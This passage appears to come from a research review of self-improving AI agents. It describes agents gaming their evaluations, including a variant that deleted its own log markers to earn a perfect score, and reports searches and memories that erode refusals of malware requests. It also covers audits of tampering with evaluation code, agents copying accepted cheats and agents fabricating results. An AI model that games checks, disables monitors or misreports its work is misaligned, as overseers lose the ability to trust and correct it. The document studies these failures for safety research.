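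In theory, a search can go wrong at every step while its score keeps rising. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a series of updates that each raise a limited, computable score and lower the true score. Suppose, for example, that a program should do 100 things and the tests check only 10 of them. If each update fixes one of the 10 and breaks two of the other 90, the program gets worse while its test results improve. The construction shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

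### How much of the gain survives on new tasks

Even without cheating, the reported gain from a search can be too high. If researchers report a scaffold's results on the same tasks used to select it, part of the gain may come from luck or from details of those tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies for reporting results on the tasks used in the search and for not comparing scaffold search with simpler ways of using the same amount of computation. They reran one search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The starting scaffold had only a shell tool, and every method had a budget of five attempts per task.

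With the starting scaffold, the models solved an average of 67.6% of tasks in one attempt. When they made five independent attempts and the benchmark's own tests picked out a successful one, they solved 82.0%. The scaffold search used the same tests as feedback. Its scaffolds solved 69.7% in a single attempt, and 79.0% when success in any of the five attempts counted. Most of the apparent benefit of the search therefore came from more attempts. Without access to the tests, the searched scaffold did slightly worse than the starting one, 67.4% to 68.2%.

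Wang, Zhu and colleagues then split the tasks, using 45 for the search, 10 to choose the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the starting and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

They interpret this as overfitting, but the evidence for that is limited. In the earlier experiment, the single-attempt gain on the search's own tasks was only about 2 points, so there was little gain that could fail to transfer. The final test was also small, with each task worth nearly 3 points. The results make a large transferable gain unlikely in this setting, but they don't show why there was none.

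Another possible explanation is that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. The large difference between Codex and Grok Build described earlier suggests that a bad scaffold can still hurt performance a lot on this benchmark.

Scaffold search did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. With Claude Opus 4.8, repeated attempts using a fixed scaffold averaged 43.3, and changing the scaffold during play raised the average to 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. However, the search adapted the scaffold to each game and then counted the best score in that same game, so these results do not test whether the scaffolds would help elsewhere.

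Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to tasks outside the search. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with 20.0% for the original.

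*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a search system that rewrites the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. The agent sees only public scores while it works on a task, and the search keeps a rewrite only if the agent's solutions do better on private data. In an eight-day run, the search accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The final agent outperformed the original on four benchmarks not used in the search.

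The final agent also did less reward hacking, although the search had not selected for this directly. On kernel tasks outside the search, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. With only 38 test cases, this was a drop from about 21 cases to 12, and the researchers do not know which rewrites caused it. One rewrite added a reminder that hidden data would determine the final score, which may have helped. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that selecting scaffolds for higher scores must increase reward hacking.

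AIDE² also changed how one task was measured. The task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed, and the final agent included a patch that kept the other cases running. Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the system repaired the evaluation rather than exploited it. That is fair, but the repair probably also raised the agent's score, because one failure no longer crashed every case. Selection could therefore favour this patch for the same reason as the change in node 114. A higher score alone does not show whether an edit made the measurement more or less accurate.

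### Telling overfitting, gaming and a disabled monitor apart

These experiments involve three problems that require different tests. An overfitted variant really solves the tasks used in the search, but its improvements don't help with other tasks. A variant that games the evaluation gets credit for work it hasn't done. When a monitor is disabled, evidence of the variant's failures no longer reaches the people or programs meant to see it.

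| Problem | Example | Result on new tasks with the same scorer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Advice in a prompt that suits only the search tasks | The gain shrinks or disappears | Test on new tasks |
| Gaming | A compiler that returns stored answers | The gain disappears if the trick depends on particular tests | Use hidden tests or a separate scorer |
| Disabled monitor | A tool that no longer logs its markers | The false result remains | Read the code changes or keep a separate log |

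A single edit can both disable a monitor and game the score, as node 114's did. New tasks would not have exposed it, because its code omitted the markers whatever the task and would probably have earned a perfect score on three hundred new tasks. A log of tool calls kept outside the agent's files could have exposed it, because the agent could not have changed the log's format.

Some newer searches are designed to prevent such edits. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one that limits which files an agent can write to and rejects changes to the benchmark or the code that runs it. The marker lines would need the same protection, even though they are part of the agent. Wang, Zhang and Shao argue that a search that can rewrite its scaffold may tamper with the code that runs, selects and records variants, as well as the code that scores them.

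## Safe behaviour that fades although no hook is removed

A search can produce an agent that refuses fewer harmful requests even if it leaves every safety hook and all the scoring code unchanged. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied such losses of safety in several kinds of self-improving agent. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

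### A better coding workflow that refused less

One of their experiments used AFlow, the tree search over workflow code, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the frozen model. The search started from a workflow with a single step, in which the model answered the request directly. It ran for 20 iterations on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and raised validation accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%.

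Shao and colleagues then tested the first workflow and the best evolved one on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as ransomware and spyware. Each request gives a function's name and inputs and describes the harm the function should do. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the responses and counted one as a refusal only if it clearly declined and contained no code. The last column shows results for the evolved workflow after the researchers added a safety instruction.

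| | First workflow | Evolved workflow | Evolved workflow with safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow refused 9 of the 160 requests, while the first workflow refused 58. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks; the judge's scale has separate scores for irrelevant and incomplete code.

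Nothing in the evolved workflow looked dangerous. The model wrote three answers independently, and then an ensemble step, another call to the same model, chose one to return. The first workflow consisted only of an answer generator, and its refusals came from the model, so the search had no separate safety check to delete.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to the ensemble step, which could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. In their example, the request was for a function that receives commands from a botnet's control server and sends spam. All three answers contained code for sending spam, but two only printed a message about contacting the server, while the third opened a connection and received commands. The ensemble step selected the third. Its instruction was to pick the "most consistent" answer, which in a vote would normally mean the one most like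 the others. The model apparently picked the answer most consistent with the description of the function instead.

This preference helps on HumanEval, where a program that does everything in the description is more likely to be correct and a refusal is always wrong. Keeping the ensemble step was therefore likely to raise the search's score, which did not measure how the step handled harmful requests.

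### Why three answers might refuse less than one

The botnet example shows how an ensemble can return more harmful code, but it doesn't explain the missing refusals, because none of the three answers was a refusal. A simple calculation suggests one explanation. Let r be the probability that a single answer refuses. If the ensemble step always prefers code to a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three answers do. If the three answers refuse independently, this happens with probability

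r³ = 0.363³ ≈ 0.048

The result, 4.8%, is close to the observed 5.6%. Under these assumptions, the model could be as likely to refuse as before, and the scaffold would discard most of its refusals.

Other rules for choosing among the same three answers would give very different results:

| Rule | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Return code if any answer contains it | 4.8% |
| Follow the majority | 30.0% |
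| Refuse if any answer refuses | 74.2% |

A real majority vote would therefore have preserved most of the refusals. The strictest rule would have doubled them, but it would probably also have caused more refusals of harmless requests.

However, the answers are unlikely to be independent. A model tends to refuse some requests almost every time and others almost never, and Shao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated answers vary little. Suppose that for a share c of requests the three answers always make the same decision, and that for the rest they are independent. If the chance of refusal is otherwise the same, the workflow refuses a share

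R = cr + (1 − c)r³

This gives 12.7% for c = 0.25, 20.5% for c = 0.5 and 33.1% for c = 0.9. Matching the observed 5.6% would require a c of about 0.03.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much smaller models' answers vary when 876 harmful prompts are repeated. Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the model in the AFlow experiment, answered each prompt with five random seeds. Its decision changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance on 9.2% of prompts at temperature 0 and 15.4% at temperature 0.3. An ensemble can lose a refusal only when the answers disagree, so if the larger model were equally stable, taking three answers instead of one would lower its refusal rate by at most about 15 percentage points, to around 21%.

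The larger model may have been less stable on the malware requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 81.3% of Larsen's prompts, and he found that models respond less consistently to prompts they comply with more often. Even so, his results make full independence hard to believe.

If the refusals were strongly correlated, something else in the evolved workflow must have reduced them, perhaps the wording around each request, since AFlow can rewrite prompts. The same model refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests at the start of another experiment by Shao and colleagues, ten percentage points more than at the start of this one. Different prompts are a plausible reason.

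The attempted repair also fits this explanation. Shao and colleagues added a sentence telling the ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions, but this raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. If each of the three answers had independently refused 36.3% of the time, about three quarters of the requests would have had at least one refusal to choose from. Either the model seldom followed the new instruction, or the three answers seldom included a refusal. Counting refusals among the individual answers would help show which was the case.

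They also point out that a repair like this can only come after someone notices the problem and finds the step responsible, because it is hard to predict what structure the search will produce.

The ensemble mechanism would have a smaller effect on a current model that refuses nearly all such requests. If the model refused 99% of them, three independent answers would all be refusals 97% of the time, so compliance would rise only from 1% to 3%. The rate could fall so far in the experiment partly because it started at 36.3%, which was already poor. The result also comes from a single search with one model from 2024, so it shows that an ordinary search for better code can have this effect but gives little evidence of how often it does.

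### Memories of harmless work

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour, even if the workflow stays the same. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from earlier tasks and reads the summaries before starting new tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model, it evolved for three rounds on 50 software issues, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it the RedCode-Gen requests with and without the accumulated memory. With the memory, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

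This is stronger evidence than the workflow experiment in one respect, because the agent refused almost everything at first. But harm increased less than refusals fell, because with the memory about a quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in the memories. The original prompt was one sentence, while the new one was much longer and encouraged the agent to learn from past successes. Shao and colleagues tried a version that described the memories as references and told the agent to make its own decision. With this version, the agent refused 66.9% of requests and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%, while the agent still solved 60% of the software issues. The instruction therefore helped without measurably reducing performance on those issues, but it restored only a minority of the lost refusals.

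They also gave Qwen2.5-72B, the model from the workflow experiment, a memory system called AgentNet. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. This drop is slightly larger in percentage points than the one in the workflow experiment, but smaller as a share of the original rate.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with more models and better controls. The agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. The models' weights stayed frozen. In the tests with a fixed memory, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which contains harmful requests for web-browsing agents, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

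They also checked whether the longer prompt was to blame, using a second memory system that adds memories as the agent works. In a control condition, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The success rates on BrowserART were as follows:

| Model | Without memories | With memories | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
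| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the memories must have mattered. In a further test with GPT-4o, retrieving more memories at a time made the agent less safe, even though each memory described harmless work.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe and sorted them by cause. In many, the memory described a general procedure for completing a task, and the agent applied it to a harmful one. In others, the memory described an action that is usually harmless but sometimes dangerous, such as lighting a flame in a house. The memories contained many examples of how to carry out a task but no examples of when to stop.

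A third cause was that some memories helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it could complete harmful requests that it had previously failed to carry out. This accounted for 5% of the cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART but 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household benchmark. Attacks can therefore succeed more often partly because the agent has become more competent. This is still a safety problem, but it needs a different remedy from a loss of refusals.

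One possible remedy is to let the agent remember refusing. Zhao and colleagues added memories from 50 harmful tasks to those from harmless ones. When the added memories included refusals, attacks succeeded much less often, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. A search that scores only harmless tasks would tend to discard such memories because they lower the score, just as it would discard a command filter that blocks legitimate commands.

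### A single refund

Safety can also change suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the agent and the customers. After each conversation, the agent stored its action and the customer's rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries. The agent's rate of unsafe responses was stable until round 60, when it jumped.

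Judging from the logs, the safe behaviour probably faded because the agent received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The timing is only approximate because there was one simulation, with ten queries per test. But an overseer who stopped testing the agent after round 50 would have missed the problem.

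Shao and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, because the agent pursued ratings at the expense of the business. The agent learned which action got higher ratings. It did not change the code that measured it, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that deleted its log markers.

They tested the same tendency in more models by writing the memories themselves. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, the records showed a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explanations of company policy. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund. In another, its records showed that patients disliked being sent to hospital, and it advised a user with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply.

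In one run of the 40 cases, a model acting as judge found Gemini 2.5 Pro's response unsafe in 39 and GPT-5's in 14. Without memories, no model gave an unsafe response. Telling the models to treat the memories as references lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. These tests show how readily a model follows a very skewed record, but not how often an agent would build one up by itself.

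Memory may also make agents more likely to fabricate results. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that depended on broken tools. The share of tasks with a fabricated result rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 60.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4.1 when the models had memories of earlier plans. Each increase is only three tasks, so chance could explain it.

### Tools and skills that outlive their first task

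Some agents write tools while they work and save them for later. Shao and colleagues gave such an agent 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a chance to write a tool. The second was similar but required more care. For example, the agent might first write a tool to unpack an archive, then receive an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite a system file.

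Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with rates from 56% to 76%. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the tool had a vulnerability. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

These figures don't establish that saving tools made the agent less safe, because there is no comparison with an agent that attempted the second task without an earlier tool. A model that writes insecure code the first time might do so the second time as well. The individual cases are more informative about the effect of reuse. In one, the agent wrote a tool that made two directories identical, as the first task required. The second task was to update a single configuration file on a production system, and the agent chose the same tool. According to the researchers, this would have deleted all the other configuration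 files in the directory. A command filter that looks only for deletion commands could miss this, because the deletion happens inside the tool.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves and reuses. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files to a team's server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, in a new session, a user asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the files to an outside address. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

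Mao and colleagues' benchmark contains 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each sequence are malicious and nine are related but harmless, in alternating groups of three. After each group, the agent updates its skills. The last three tasks are harmless and take place in a new session, where only the skills remain from earlier work. They tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7.

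All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the new-session tasks. Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones reduced this to 1.5%, and without any skill updates it was close to zero. So most of the harm depended on exposure to malicious tasks, which an ordinary benchmark search may never encounter. This is consistent with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, because their agents faced openly harmful requests after learning from harmless work, whereas the final tasks here were harmless.

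Skill updates raised harm on the malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations. Measuring usefulness would not have revealed this, because the updates also raised success on the harmless learning tasks in 15 combinations. Checking skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them reduced the harm in later tests but also made the agent less useful.

### Newer models and searches that preserved safety

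No one appears to have repeated the AFlow experiment with a model from 2026. The newer studies of memory and skills suggest that the general problem persists, but they tested agents that accumulate experience rather than searches that compare many scaffolds and keep the best.

The closest recent test of a scaffold search had a milder result. In the GEPA runs by So and colleagues, described earlier, the final scaffolds led to credential misuse only with a weaker model than the one used in the search. The gap between models was even wider with a scaffold that had lost three of its four safeguards in another of their searches. The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused credentials in 57.5% of runs, compared with 2.5% for DeepSeek and at most 5% for two stronger models. GPT-6-Luna's unchanged compliance across the five chemistry scaffolds described earlier also suggests that some current models are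 less sensitive to the scaffold around them.

Some methods also left safety largely unchanged. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, six of the 21 combinations caused no harm in the new session, and four of those six used an update method called SkillOpt. With the agent OpenClaw, however, SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills with very broad instructions. The agent never retrieved them during the test, so the lack of harm may have depended on which tasks came up.

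Changing a scaffold can strengthen safe behaviour as well as weaken it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster in which an evolutionary search for safe multi-agent scaffolds improved safety by 79.4%. The search targeted safety directly, so the result does not suggest that ordinary searches for task performance would do the same.

Measured improvements in safety can also be false. In *Harmony Harness*, the variant with a perfect safety score appeared to complete all 30 search tasks and block every exploit, whereas the original scaffold had a combined score of 46.7 out of 100 on the same tasks. In repeated runs with the Darwin Gödel Machine, some variants had written the pattern of crashes in the search tasks into their own code.

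## How often integrity failures appear and how long they last

Node 114, the Darwin Gödel Machine variant without log markers, was discovered because of its perfect score, so cases like it are a poor guide to how common such edits are. Measuring their frequency requires checking every change in a run. Wang, Zhang and Shao did this for the published runs of five systems in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, after testing how well language models can do the checking.

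### Five roles and seven obligations

Wang and colleagues classify each faulty edit by its role and its obligation. The role is the operation in which the fault occurs:

- execution: loading, configuring and running a variant
- evaluation: turning the results of a run into scores or judgments
- selection: accepting, rejecting or choosing variants
- recording: storing versions, results and decisions
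- propagation: supplying variants, records or memory to later iterations

The obligation is the condition that the edit breaks.

| Obligation | Condition that must hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record or output matches what happened |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure that governs a computation or decision |
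| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within the permitted limits |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item points to the right producer, run and version |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present |

Suppose a program correctly computes an accuracy of 0.62, but an edit makes it save 1.0. The role is recording because the evaluation worked, and the obligation is representational fidelity because the stored number doesn't match the result. If the edit had made the program leave failed tasks out of the calculation, the role would be evaluation and the obligation probably completeness.

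An auditor assigns both labels by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit helped the variant. This makes the labels easier to apply, but an accidental bug can count as tampering. The scheme only partly covers safety hooks. Deleting a coding agent's command filter would probably count as an execution fault that breaks an access boundary, but a workflow that makes the agent refuse less often would not count.

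### Testing auditors with planted edits

Real scaffold changes lack reliable labels, and short invented examples would be too easy because real changes often span several files. Wang and colleagues therefore planted edits in real changes, as software engineers insert bugs into a program to check whether their tests catch them. They took recorded changes from AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, HyperAgents. GPT-5.6 Sol added one to five pairs of edits to each change.

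The two edits in a pair are in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one of them breaks an obligation. In the example above, the harmless edit might round the accuracy to two decimal places before saving it. Sol wrote both edits, so an auditor could not spot the tampering just by recognising Sol's style.

There were two tests, each with about 1,800 samples. In the classification test, the auditor received the whole change, the original files and certain line numbers, and decided whether those lines were tampering. In the localisation test, it had to find any tampering itself. For localisation, recall is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless twins that it flagged.

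| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation recall | False positives | Cost of localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
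| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate model when it had information about where to look. Without that information, Sol found the most tampering, and Luna found somewhat less at about a thirtieth of Sol's cost. The trained Qwen model had high recall only because it flagged nearly everything, including four fifths of the harmless edits.

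Identifying what was wrong with an edit was much harder than detecting that something was wrong. In the classification test, Claude Opus 5 identified the right role for 47.6% of the planted tampering and the right obligation for 49.5%. These figures count the edits it missed as errors.

### What the audit found in released runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, chosen mainly for its low cost, to audit the main runs of four self-improving systems, calling it once per iteration. They added ScientistOne to the audit, an automated research system whose agents can change their workspaces and shared settings, though it does not evolve its own scaffold.

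| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings carried by final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS (Meta Agent Search) | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

Dividing each system's total findings by its findings per iteration gives about 450 audited iterations for HyperAgents, 140 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 130 for ADAS, 115 for AFlow and 54 for ScientistOne. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, iterations with at least one finding averaged nearly two.

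The systems also differed in the kinds of fault found. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, and half were breaches of procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording, and the obligations broken most often were representational fidelity (27%) and completeness (22%). Almost half of AFlow's few findings concerned provenance. In ADAS, the largest category was execution, at 42%.

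To measure how long findings persisted, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of the best agent at each iteration and counted the findings that were still active. The last column of the table gives the averages for the final best agents. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of these findings appeared in the first ten iterations and remained until the runs ended, after 80 to 100 iterations. Several of AFlow's final agents had no active findings. The released files for ADAS don't record which agents descend from which, so their ancestry couldn't be traced.

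### How far to trust the counts

A single model, Luna, produced all of these findings, and its error rates come from planted edits. Its false-positive rate is 6.3%, but the share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common tampering is. If half of all edits were tampering, as in the planted pairs, about 92% of Luna's flags would be correct. That share would fall to 57% if one edit in ten were tampering, and to 11% if one in a hundred were.

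When a change contains many harmless edits, the auditor also has more chances to flag one by mistake. If Luna flagged each harmless edit independently 6.3% of the time, it would flag at least one in 48% of changes with ten such edits and in 62% of changes with fifteen, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1%. These estimates are probably too high, because the harmless twins were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits do not. But the test measured mistakes only on the twins, not on the original code around them, and a released run consists entirely of original code. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but their main results include no error rate from this check. The counts could also be too low, since Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering.

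The differences in fault types between the systems are even less certain. In the localisation test, Luna detected the tampering and identified the right role in 40.2% of cases, and detected it and identified the right obligation in 46.0%. Among the edits it detected, it got the role right only a little more than half the time. Luna's classification errors could partly explain the contrast between 59% evaluation faults in one system and 30% recording faults in another.

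A finding can also be correct without involving a safety hook or even an inflated score. ADAS has the highest share of flagged iterations, although its meta-agent writes only the function that answers a task and is not meant to edit the shared framework. Many of its findings are therefore probably faults in how an agent does its work, rather than attempts to falsify its results.

The code of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent contains a fault that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. One of the changes that Zhang and colleagues print in full makes the agent summarise its history when it becomes too long. A comment says that tool results are kept as they are, but the code keeps only the last two messages and replaces everything earlier with a summary. An auditor could reasonably call this a breach of representational fidelity, since the agent's record no longer matches what its tools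 returned, but the change removes no safeguard.

The audit is good evidence that integrity faults of some kind are common in these systems, though the exact percentages are uncertain. It does not measure how often a search removes a command filter, a spending limit or a written safety rule, because the starting agents had few such safeguards to remove.

### Inherited or favoured?

Tampering found in the final best agents may not have helped them win. A fault can also last because nobody repairs it, or because it is inherited along with a useful edit. A parent's score largely carries over to its children. In the main SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, He found that a difference of 10 points between two parents predicted a difference of about 6.5 points between their children. A lineage that does well early may therefore keep doing well while retaining its faults.

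To tell whether selection favoured tampering, we would need to compare the findings in winning lineages with the number expected if tampering had no effect on which agents became parents. If no later edit repairs a fault, that number is

expected findings = edits in the lineage × findings per edit

Wang and colleagues do not report how many edits each winning lineage contains, so the audit alone is not enough to settle the question. However, Zhang and colleagues list all six changes that led to the best agent in their SWE-bench run. At 1.18 findings per iteration, six typical changes would introduce about 7.1 findings. The final best agents had an average of 3.5. If this average covers the system's two main runs, on SWE-bench and Polyglot, the two agents had seven findings in total. Even if all seven were in the SWE-bench agent, it would have no more than expected.

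This comparison gives no sign that tampering helped agents win, but it is too rough to show that selection worked against tampering. Later edits may have repaired some faults. The figure of 1.18 also comes from all the audited changes, including those that broke the agent and so could not be inherited. About half of the attempts on SWE-bench and a quarter of those on Polyglot failed to produce a working agent, according to He. If broken agents had more findings than working ones, the expected number for a surviving lineage would be lower than 7.1.

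For HyperAgents there is no such list of changes, but a simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose every new agent picks its parent at random from all earlier agents, with no regard to scores. The number of edits in the lineage of agent n is then, on average,

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For the hundredth agent, this comes to about 5.2 edits. At 0.94 findings per edit, that agent would carry about 4.9 findings, close to the 5.2 that the audit found in the final best agents. The close match may be a coincidence. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), the real search favours parents that perform well and have few working children, and some attempts fail altogether. But the calculation shows that a search could end with about five findings in its best agent without favouring tampering.

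The same model explains why some findings are so old. Early agents have had more time to gain descendants, so about two of the 5.2 edits in the hundredth agent's lineage would come from the first ten iterations. We would therefore expect inheritance alone to keep a fault from iteration 5 active at iteration 100, provided that nobody removes it. Such a fault is still a practical problem because it can end up in the agent that people use, even if nobody selected for it.

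Useful checks can last just as long. The first of the six changes in the SWE-bench lineage added a check that rejects solutions that are empty or alter only test files, and the final agent still had it. The check helped the agent avoid submissions that could not fix the problem, so selection would tend to favor agents that kept it.

The audit data would allow a better comparison. Researchers could take all the working agents created at about the same point in a run and check whether those with findings later had more descendants than those without. They would also need to separate findings that raise the score from those that don't change it, since selection can favour only the first kind.

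### Copying an accepted cheat

A fault can also spread between variants that share no recent ancestor. In Meta Agent Search and Meta-Harness, the proposer reads the code and scores of many earlier variants. If one of them got a high score through a trick, the proposer might copy it into an unrelated variant. Tracing lineages would not reveal this, because each copy would look like a new fault. No one appears to have measured such copying in a scaffold search, but two recent studies measured it among agents that solve programming tasks.

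In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

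Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that audited the runs above. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which were marked "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked "accepted", 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

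A score in an archive could act much like the "accepted" label. The rule for acceptance influenced agents even without an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. A proposer in a scaffold search usually knows that high scores count, and it can see which variants achieved them.

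Marking a cheat as bad reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a second copy of Luna reviewed the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Luna evidently could copy a cheat even though it could recognise one when reviewing. An archive that keeps rejected variants as lessons for the proposer might therefore also give it cheats that work.

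Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller (39% compared with 32%). A proposer that starts each round afresh might also lose the habit, but an archive lets it read the original code again.

Vaid did not evolve scaffolds. The agents' weights and instructions stayed fixed, and the agents copied answers to a problem rather than changes to themselves. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

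Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested something closer to reading an archive, because their agents saw code written for other tasks. They trained small models until these learned to fool the test program, for instance by adding a file that makes it report failures as passes. They then gave other models some of the resulting code as references for a new task. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions when given three references from the model that had learned to add this file, and in 84.9% when given ten. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Here an OpenAI model resisted and a Claude model cheated most often, the reverse of Vaid's pattern, so a model that resists cheating in one setting may not be a safe proposer in another.

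Hu and colleagues also worked out when a trick spreads from one group of agents to the next. Let x be the share of passing programs that cheat, and suppose it is small. An agent that reads k of these programs has a chance of about kx of seeing a cheat. If it does, it copies the cheat successfully with probability θ. An agent that sees no cheats writes a passing program with probability u. The share of cheats in the next group is then about Rx, where

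R = kθ/u

The trick spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent reads five programs and copies a cheat 5% of the time. If honest attempts pass half the time, R is 0.5 and the share of cheats halves at each step. If honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, R is 2.5 and the share grows quickly.

The experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains of agents after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one trick became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

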